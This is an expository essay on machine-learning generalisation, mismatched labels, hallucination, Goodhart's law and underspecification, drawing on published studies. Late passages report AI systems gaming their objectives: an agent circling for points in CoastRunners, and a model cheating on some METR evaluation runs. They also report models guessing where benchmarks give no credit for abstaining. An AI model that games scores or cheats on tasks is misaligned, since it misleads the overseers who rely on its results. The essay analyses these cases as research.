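The argument about combinations of inputs does not apply to deep networks, because their layers' weights multiply each other. Researchers have looked for other properties that might explain which solution the optimiser reaches, mainly the margin, the flatness of the loss and the noise in the gradient.

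An example's margin measures how clearly the model classifies it correctly. Log loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a linear classifier has margins of 10 and 20 on two examples. The remaining losses are about 0.00005 and 0.000000002, so almost all of the gradient comes from the example closer to the boundary. Continued training therefore turns the boundary towards the position that makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. For deep networks, Sterkenburg and colleagues report that generalisation bounds based on margins and norms are typically vacuous once the network fits its training data perfectly.

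Flatness means that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers expect flat solutions to predict better, but flatness can't explain the choice between perfect fits in linear models, because they all have the same curvature, as Zhang and colleagues note. The weights (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) are equally flat, though they give different predictions for new inputs.

The flatness of a network's loss can also change while the function the network computes stays the same. For example, a network with two positive weights might multiply a positive input by b and then by a. If it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², and at a perfect fit the second derivatives with respect to a and b add up to 2(a² + b²). This sum is 4 when a = b = 1 but about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks compute the same function. A useful measure of flatness would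 have to correct for such rescaling of the weights.

Gradient noise, which comes from training on a few examples at a time, can push training towards flat solutions. In the tiny network, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. A step of size η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, which gives

$$a^2-b^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

If the recorded output jumps between 0.5 and 1.5, g keeps changing sign but g² stays positive, so each small step brings a and b slightly closer together, towards the flattest fit. With a constant output, g becomes zero once the fit is perfect, and a and b stop changing. Here the noise makes the solution flatter without changing what the network computes on average, so the fact that a solution is flatter doesn't show that it predicts better.

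Evidence from small networks suggests that the noise in gradient descent is not the main source of their good predictions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; final version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared the functions that gradient descent finds with those found by drawing weights at random and keeping only perfect fits. The two methods favoured roughly the same functions. They cite an earlier study that found the same approximate agreement for many datasets and architectures. If so, much of the preference for these functions comes from how the architecture turns weights into functions, before any training.

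According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the double-descent curve exactly for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but a complete theory that also covers deep networks "remains elusive".

### A smooth part and narrow spikes

Fitting noise is harmless if each noisy example affects very few predictions. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new mango the label of the most similar one in the sample, fits the sample perfectly but lacks this property.

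Suppose a rule based on colour and softness gives the right verdict for 90 percent of mangoes of every kind, and the other 10 percent are exceptions. In a very large sample, the nearest neighbour of a new mango is almost identical to it, so the rule gives both the same verdict. The prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two is an exception, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Taking the majority of the three nearest neighbours lowers this to about 12 percent, but no longer fits the sample perfectly.

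Suppose the shopper knows the rule and follows it everywhere except within 0.001 of a mango she has tasted, where she repeats her recorded verdict. This also fits the sample perfectly. If her 1,000 mangoes are spread evenly over the square, the circles around them cover at most about 0.3 percent of it. Her error rate is 18 percent inside the circles and 10 percent elsewhere, or about 10.03 percent overall. With the nearest-neighbour rule, the 1,000 mangoes divide the whole square between them, so each exception makes predictions worse over a much larger region.

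In *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found this kind of structure in linear regression with many inputs and in simplified two-layer networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the learned function as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise without making the predictions less accurate.

A small calculation shows how the minimum-norm rule can produce the two parts. Take twenty crates with the earlier mix of prices, which average 30 euros. Every crate has one input that is always 1 and a private tag, an input that equals s for this crate and 0 for all others. The model gives the shared input a weight c and each tag its own weight vᵢ, so a perfect fit requires c + s·vᵢ = yᵢ for every crate. Among all perfect fits, the one with the smallest norm has

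$$c=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+s^2}$$

For s = 1, c is 600/21, or about 28.6. The tag of an 80-euro crate gets a weight of about 51.4, so the model fits that crate's price exactly. A new crate's tag never occurred in training and has a weight of zero, so the model predicts 28.6, unaffected by the memorised deviations. With 2,000 training crates in the same proportions, the prediction is 29.99, almost exactly the mean that minimises squared error.

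If s² = 20, however, twenty crates give c = 15. The tags now account for half of the common price level as well as the noise, so the model badly underestimates the price of every new crate. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit in both cases, so whether that fit is harmless depends on the inputs.

### Simplicity as the explanation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that benign interpolation needs no new theory and is not unique to neural networks. He recommends combining a very flexible hypothesis class with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others rather than a restriction on which ones are allowed.

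Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms and larger penalties on the higher-degree ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line, because every higher coefficient can be zero. The higher terms are used only when they are needed to fit the data. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty described both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and it could also fit pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size. Wilson also cites experiments in which networks with a mild preference for symmetric functions often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data were only approximately symmetric.

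To test whether a preference for simple functions causes good predictions, Mingard and colleagues weakened that preference in an otherwise similar network. Their networks learned functions that take seven zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random predicted no better than chance.

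To measure which functions a network tends to produce before training, they drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded the results. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. A standard deviation of 8 weakened this tendency. Both kinds of network then reached zero error on the training data, but when the target function was simple, the one with the weaker tendency towards simple functions made far more mistakes on unseen data. When the target was very complex, both did poorly.

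The preference for simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each appears with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probabilities are proportional to 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ instead, the total probability of functions of complexity 100 would be about 1,000 times the formula's value at complexity zero. In the experiment, the more weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but that bias was still too weak.

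This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and good predictions, because Mingard and colleagues changed the preference for simplicity and found that the errors changed too. But the problems were very small, and the preference helped only when the target was simple.

### Does a theorem connect simplicity to prediction?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may favour simple models but deny that this explains why the models predict well. A theorem in classical theory bounds the generalisation gap using the capacity of the model class. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of a single function, such as a low norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity. In their view, calling the preference for simple models "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look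 like a familiar rule of method.

They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it, an objection that also applies to Solomonoff induction. For instance, if we measure the second coordinate in the earlier one-input example in units a tenth as large, the input (1, 2) becomes (1, 20). Gradient descent from zero then ends at weights of about (0.012, 0.249), and the prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.012, although the data describe the same situation.

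Wilson's answer is a theorem that does apply to single models. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P, which gives each function h in a countable class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class then satisfies

$$R(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

With M equally weighted functions, this is essentially the earlier bound for finite classes. If the weight instead halves with each extra bit needed to describe a function, a model that compresses to a small file gets a small penalty, however many parameters it has. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution over functions. According to Wilson, such bounds give informative guarantees even for some models with billions of parameters.

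The random-label experiment is a good test of this approach. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, a network that compressed to 8,000 bits and made no training errors would have a true risk of at most about 0.24. But 50,000 random labels with ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them can't normally be compressed below that size. The bound then exceeds 1 and correctly guarantees nothing. Unlike a capacity bound, it can distinguish a network trained on real labels from the same network trained on random ones.

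The bound is much weaker on noisy data. In a yes-or-no problem with 10 percent noise, a model that fits the data perfectly has to store which training examples are exceptions, which takes about 0.47 bits per example on average. The bound then stays at about 0.40 or higher, however large the sample, even if the true risk is close to 0.10, as it was in the shopper example. The bound allows for models that memorise noise, but it doesn't explain why they predict nearly as well as possible.

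Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss compression bounds, and reply that the guarantee depends on the choice of prior. The theorem holds equally for a prior that favours functions we would call complicated. It gives a good guarantee only if a function with a high prior weight fits the data, and the theorem does not make that likely. They note that a 2022 paper on such bounds, by Lotfi and colleagues, supplies the missing reason by citing the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is an assumption about the world.

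This reply seems right, but it narrows the original objection. If a network fits 50,000 real labels and compresses well, the guarantee for that network holds without assuming that the world is simple, provided the examples were drawn independently from the distribution in question and the compression scheme was fixed in advance. Why real data so often allow such a fit remains unexplained.

### Three ways to close the gap

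The boldest answer is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2025) proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too general to help. To explain the success of machine learning by the world's simplicity, one needs a reason to believe in that simplicity apart from the success itself, even though the success could be taken as evidence for it. One would also have to specify the language in which the world is simple.

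Another explanation is that the data are simple because people make datasets. They choose the categories, standardise the measurements and discard unclear cases, which may leave patterns that a network can find easily. CIFAR-10 fits this description because its pictures are all the same size and show ten familiar kinds of thing. Text from the internet fits it less well because developers collect most of it as they find it, so much of its structure must come from language itself.

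The most modest answer is that each preference suits some domains and not others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who argue that the preference for simple functions in common networks comes from one standard component. That preference is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other problems, such as data in tables. Batterman and Woodward (2025) describe in more detail the structure that makes images learnable. They argue that the pixels of real photographs are correlated in characteristic ways, with similar patterns at different scales, and that deep networks are good at exploiting these correlations.

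This modest answer best fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. The small Inception network and the fully connected one each have about 1.7 million weights, and both fit the true labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly, but Inception's test accuracy is 86 percent and the fully connected network's is 52 percent. Inception applies the same weights to small patches across the whole picture, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. A general preference for simple functions wouldn't account for this difference unless the measure of simplicity already reflected facts about images. Explaining why a network predicts well would then require studying its domain, though Batterman and Woodward leave open the possibility that the same statistical patterns also occur outside images.

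## When the recorded target is not what is wanted

The shopper wants mangoes that her dinner guests will enjoy, but her notebook contains only her own verdicts. Suppose she likes 80 percent of mangoes with a certain colour and softness, while her guests, who prefer firmer fruit, like 40 percent of them. A model that minimises log loss on her notebook learns to predict 0.8 for these mangoes. Adding her verdicts on another million mangoes only brings the prediction closer to 0.8, and the model will appear accurate when tested on her verdicts.

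With squared loss, we can write down the error that remains. Let Y be the recorded outcome and T the intended target. The best prediction of Y at an input x is its mean there, and the expected squared error of that prediction as a guess about T is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\mathbb{E}[Y|x])^2\,\big|\,x\big]=\mathrm{Var}(T|x)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y|x]-\mathbb{E}[T|x]\big)^2$$

The variance is the noise in the target itself. The other term is the squared gap between the two means, which does not depend on the sample size or the optimiser. The shopper could correct for random label flips if she knew the flip rates, but to close this gap she needs information about her guests, which her notebook does not contain.

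### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses, and use commercial algorithms to select the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They obtained its risk scores, along with medical records and insurance claims, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

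The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of their insurance claims. It did not use the patient's race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Black and White patients with similar scores from the algorithm went on to have similar costs. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and childcare,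 and to lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

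They also trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model was trained on total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was trained on the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. The health model was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model's group. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining the original algorithm on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

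### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they cannot measure a person's intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and a score's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the intended construct. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same construct and should not vary with things the construct does not depend on.

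Cost looks like a reasonable measure of need by the first standard, since sicker patients cost more on average, but it fails the second. Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher than White patients with the same risk score, along with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because they had laboratory results as well as bills. Testing the model's accuracy on the recorded label would not have revealed the problem, because the test labels were costs too.

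The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than they appear.

### Correct labels for the wrong question

A label can be correct and of the right kind but still not record what is wanted. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Rich Caruana trained a neural network that predicted deaths well. However, a rule-learning algorithm trained on the same data learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was probably because doctors often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to send low-risk patients home would have sent home people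 who badly needed treatment.

The records accurately showed who died under the care they actually received, but the doctors wanted to know who would be most at risk if everyone received the same care. Suppose the risk of death under ordinary care is 20 percent for asthmatics and 10 percent for others, but asthmatics receive intensive care, which lowers their risk to 5 percent. A model trained on the records will rank asthmatics as the safer group, which is correct given the care each group received.

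Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the variable that decision-makers have in mind and the one that even perfect labels would record. He distinguishes it from data-entry errors, tests that miss a disease, and proxies of a different kind, such as using cost to measure illness. A hospital can replace cost with a better label, but it has no record of how asthmatics would have fared without special treatment, and it can't ethically withhold that treatment to find out. More data from the same hospital wouldn't expose the bias, because its doctors would still treat asthmatics differently.

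Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so metrologists use theory and further experiments to estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the frequency would be at zero density. Tal wants developers likewise to state which conditions they would hold equal and estimate how far their data depart from those conditions. Causal inference can help, but it requires medical knowledge about which differences matter.

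Tal considers the objection that a predictive model should be judged only by how well it predicts the actual world. This is right for some uses. A hospital estimating how many pneumonia deaths to expect next winter wants the actual risk, including the effects of intensive care. But the same model can be dangerously wrong for deciding whom to admit, so its accuracy means little unless we know what the prediction is for.

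### When annotators disagree

In the medical cases, there was a fact about each patient's health that the label failed to capture. It is less clear that there is such a fact when people supply the labels and disagree, for example when six out of ten people say that a comment is insulting.

On one view, the comment either is or isn't insulting, and the people on one side have made a mistake. Developers can then take a majority vote, or estimate the error rates and apply the corrections for noisy labels. If each annotator is independently right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 annotators is right about 98 percent of the time.

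On the other view, people have different standards, and the split is part of what the model should learn. Developers would then train on the proportions, known as soft labels. Log loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, and adding annotators only makes the estimate of the split more precise.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, point out that a majority vote can give the same label to a unanimous case and a heavily disputed one. They also doubt that a few votes justify exact proportions. If seven annotators see a cat, two a dog and one a fox, their method assumes only that "cat" has a probability of at least 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3 open. They train a network with two outputs, one to minimise the loss under the least favourable assignment of the 0.3 and the other under the most favourable. The midpoint of the outputs is the prediction, and the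 distance between them shows how much the annotations left unsettled. Wang and Chau report a good balance of accuracy and calibration, but their theoretical guarantee assumes that the allowed range contains the true label probabilities.

A six-to-four split is compatible with both views, so the votes alone don't show which is right. It helps to ask what would make the annotators agree. A sharper photograph should settle a disagreement about a blurry one, so it makes sense to treat that disagreement as error. But if the annotators still disagree about the comment after learning its full context, somebody has to supply a standard for calling the minority mistaken. If the split itself is the target, the developers must decide whose judgements count, because ten other people might split differently.

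### What next-word prediction targets

The log loss used in pretraining is lowest when a language model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If 30 percent of the texts that begin a certain sentence complete it with a popular misconception, the model with the lowest loss gives that completion a probability of 30 percent.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models would produce falsehoods even if every training text were true. A model could avoid this by, for example, always answering "I don't know" or only repeating its training texts, but it would then predict new text badly.

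Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set up a test in which half the items come from the true text and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as a classifier, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

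$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err_test is the classifier's error rate on this test. Each error that the model wrongly accepts comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. When the model wrongly rejects valid statements, it gives them less probability than the text does. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and if there are few valid statements compared with errors, most of it goes to errors.

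The term δ measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the text and in the model's output. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would lower the model's log loss.

Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern predicts them and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By Alan Turing's estimate, about 20 percent of new birthday statements will then be about people whose birthday never appears in the text. The text states dates confidently, so a calibrated model must do so too, even when its training text gives no basis for them. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the theorem gives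 an error rate of at least about 18 percent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had proved a similar result for a setting without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

These results don't make false statements inevitable in finished chatbots. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never invent anything, though it wouldn't be calibrated to the text.

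### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could in principle remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers for the fact that it doesn't. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns a point and everything else, including admitting ignorance, earns nothing, its expected score is 68 with guessing and 60 without. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

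They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model that guesses expects −28 points instead of 68.

The theorem about pretraining is sound under its assumptions, but the argument about benchmarks is weaker. It shows that guessing is the best policy under common scoring rules, without measuring how much those rules contribute to guessing in real models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that changing a benchmark's scoring changes training only where developers also train on that benchmark. The new scoring could still influence which models they release.

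*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the diagnosis and argues that false statements come from the architecture, which represents patterns in text without any connection to what the text is about. On this view, a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as one more pattern, but it can't detect when it lacks knowledge, so rewarding abstention won't solve the problem.

The strong form of this claim doesn't fit the evidence well. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. Learned abstention is useful if the model abstains mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly, whether or not we call that knowledge.

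Merely stating the scoring rule seems to do much less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposed rule on twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Moon also reports that, in a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answers.

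### Selecting hard on a flawed score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. We can see how this can happen in a small model. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and a proxy score that equals its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We pick the candidate with the highest score.

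The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, but selection still helps. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a loophole that adds 20 points to its error and nothing to its quality.

| Candidates | Winner's average quality, ordinary errors | Winner's average quality, rare loophole |
|---|---|---|
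| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

Among 100 candidates, usually none has the loophole. Among 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has it, and such a candidate wins even if its quality is mediocre. Among 10,000, about ten have it, and selection picks the best of those ten. If the loophole also lowered quality by 3 points, the winner would be worse on average than a candidate picked at random. The average winning score rises as the number of candidates grows, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

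The same thing happens in training when an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well without doing what was wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

### Does training deliver what it optimises?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use results of this kind to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They first dispute the assumption that a trained model minimises its training objective over the real distribution of cases, citing the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors that make up a model's excess risk. They add that even a perfect minimiser would fall short of the developers' intentions, because no formula fully captures those intentions.

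Training almost certainly misses the exact minimum, but this establishes little, because a model can miss the minimum and still predict almost as well as possible. A small average shortfall can still matter if it comes from a few disastrous cases. Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as non-negative, although the optimisation error can be negative.

The argument from Goodhart's law is stronger. Maier and colleagues cite El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who prove that optimising a proxy remains useful if extreme errors in the proxy are rare compared with extreme values of the true goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default.

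But not knowing which case applies is not evidence for the worst one, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. If nobody can locate the breaking point, developers also can't tell whether the proposed limit comes before it. They can, however, measure the target in other ways during training and stop when those measures get worse, just as the shopper could serve a few mangoes to her guests. Such checks are much harder for a goal as vague as satisfying human preferences, so the case for caution is strongest for goals like that. The further conclusion, that optimisation leads to a loss of human control, also depends on whether a trained system itself seeks a high score.

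### Two disputed scores

Benchmark scores are also proxies, and they can be too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems and counts a solution as correct if it passes certain tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems where such flaws were most likely. The flaws matter most when comparing strong models. These models solve most of the sound problems, so the remaining differences between their scores may reflect how well their solutions match the quirks of the tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores.

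In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider them robust.

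Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have completed the task honestly if it couldn't cheat. Whether it would have is a counterfactual question, like the one about asthmatics, and METR could answer it only by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

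## Models that score equally well and behave differently

Even when the recorded labels are exactly what the shopper wants, training may not determine which rule she ends up with. Suppose every round mango at her usual market is yellow and good, and every long one is green and bad. A rule that accepts round mangoes and a rule that accepts yellow ones will both have zero loss on her sample and a perfect score on any test set from that market.

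At another market, the round mangoes are still the good ones, but some are green and some of the long ones are yellow, so shape and colour agree for only 60 percent of the fruit. The shape rule is still perfect there, but the colour rule's accuracy falls to 60 percent. Such pairs of rules exist for every incomplete dataset, by the same counting argument that underlies the no-free-lunch theorems. If 2 percent of her mangoes had been long and yellow, the colour rule would have had a 2 percent error rate, and empirical risk minimisation would have selected the shape rule.

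Models that make mistakes can also differ within the original market. If the answers are yes or no, two models disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If each has error rate e, and both are wrong on a share b of the cases, they disagree on a share 2(e − b). Two models with 10 percent error disagree on 20 percent of cases if they never make the same mistake, on 18 percent if their mistakes are independent, and on none if their mistakes coincide.

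### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, which says that a class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman's scientific concern was that two statisticians can fit different models to the same data and draw different conclusions about the mechanism that produced it.

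Later work made the idea precise. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a satisfactory reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε, and collects every model in the class whose error on a test set is at most ε higher:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \widehat{\text{err}}(f)\le\widehat{\text{err}}(f_0)+\varepsilon\}$$

The models that perform almost as well as the best one on a task form its Rashomon set. If models in this set give conflicting predictions for the same case, the problem has predictive multiplicity, a term that Marx and colleagues introduced in 2020.

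D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked whether ordinary training procedures choose arbitrarily among models that score equally well. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The differences between these models become a problem when the models are used on data from a different distribution.

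D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic without noise. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the standard equations predict that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak if D is 10, and less than 5 percent if D is 2. In the simulations, the value of D at which gradient descent started determined the forecast.

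They then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested the networks on the usual ImageNet test and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

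| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Average accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement between two copies, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Each ResNet-50 copy misclassifies 24 percent of ImageNet images. If two copies made independent mistakes, they would disagree on at least 37 percent of the images, but they disagree on only 16 percent because they share most of their errors. Part of the disagreement on ObjectNet also comes from low accuracy, since each picture has many possible wrong labels and two copies can give it different ones.

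The copies' accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence that they had learned different things. The standard deviation of accuracy across copies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on the heavily pixelated ones.

Other tests gave similar results. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions, because only one skin type showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain.

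D'Amour and colleagues also trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They then compared each model's ratings of how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so models with nearly the same score relied on gender to very different degrees.

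### Shortcuts

The colour rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test data but is not the intended solution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of learning shortcuts. The paper describes related problems in comparative psychology and education, which suggests that the tendency is not unique to neural networks.

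Some shortcuts come from the data rather than from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that the lesion's appearance might not, so the most accurate predictor for that dataset had to use them. Retraining with another seed would therefore reproduce the defect. The gender associations, however, varied from copy to copy, so neither the data nor the architecture made them inevitable.

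The distinction affects the remedy. To stop a network using ink marks, developers must change the data or accept a lower score on it. With underspecification, they may be able to find a better model with the same score, and D'Amour and colleagues found that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce accuracy on the original test. Developers have to specify that behaviour and test for it, for instance by checking a retinal model on images from a new camera. They can also add outside knowledge. In the epidemic example, if doctors measure how long patients stay infectious, D is known and β can be calculated from the growth rate.

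These older experiments used networks that are small by current standards, but more recent work finds similar ambiguity in other settings. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally accurate time-series models produce different forecast trajectories. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) studies systems in which small differences grow rapidly. If the gap between two forecasts doubles every day, a gap of 0.1 percent grows to about 100 percent in ten days, so models that are interchangeable for forecasting tomorrow can differ too much to substitute for each other next week.

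### People judged by one of many models

Suppose two credit models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, and no applicant is misjudged by both. Then for 200 applicants, one model recommends a loan and the other a refusal, and each model is right in 100 of these cases. Whenever two yes-or-no models are equally accurate, each is right in exactly half of the cases on which they disagree. For the 200 applicants, the models' accuracy therefore gives the bank no more reason to follow either model than to toss a coin.

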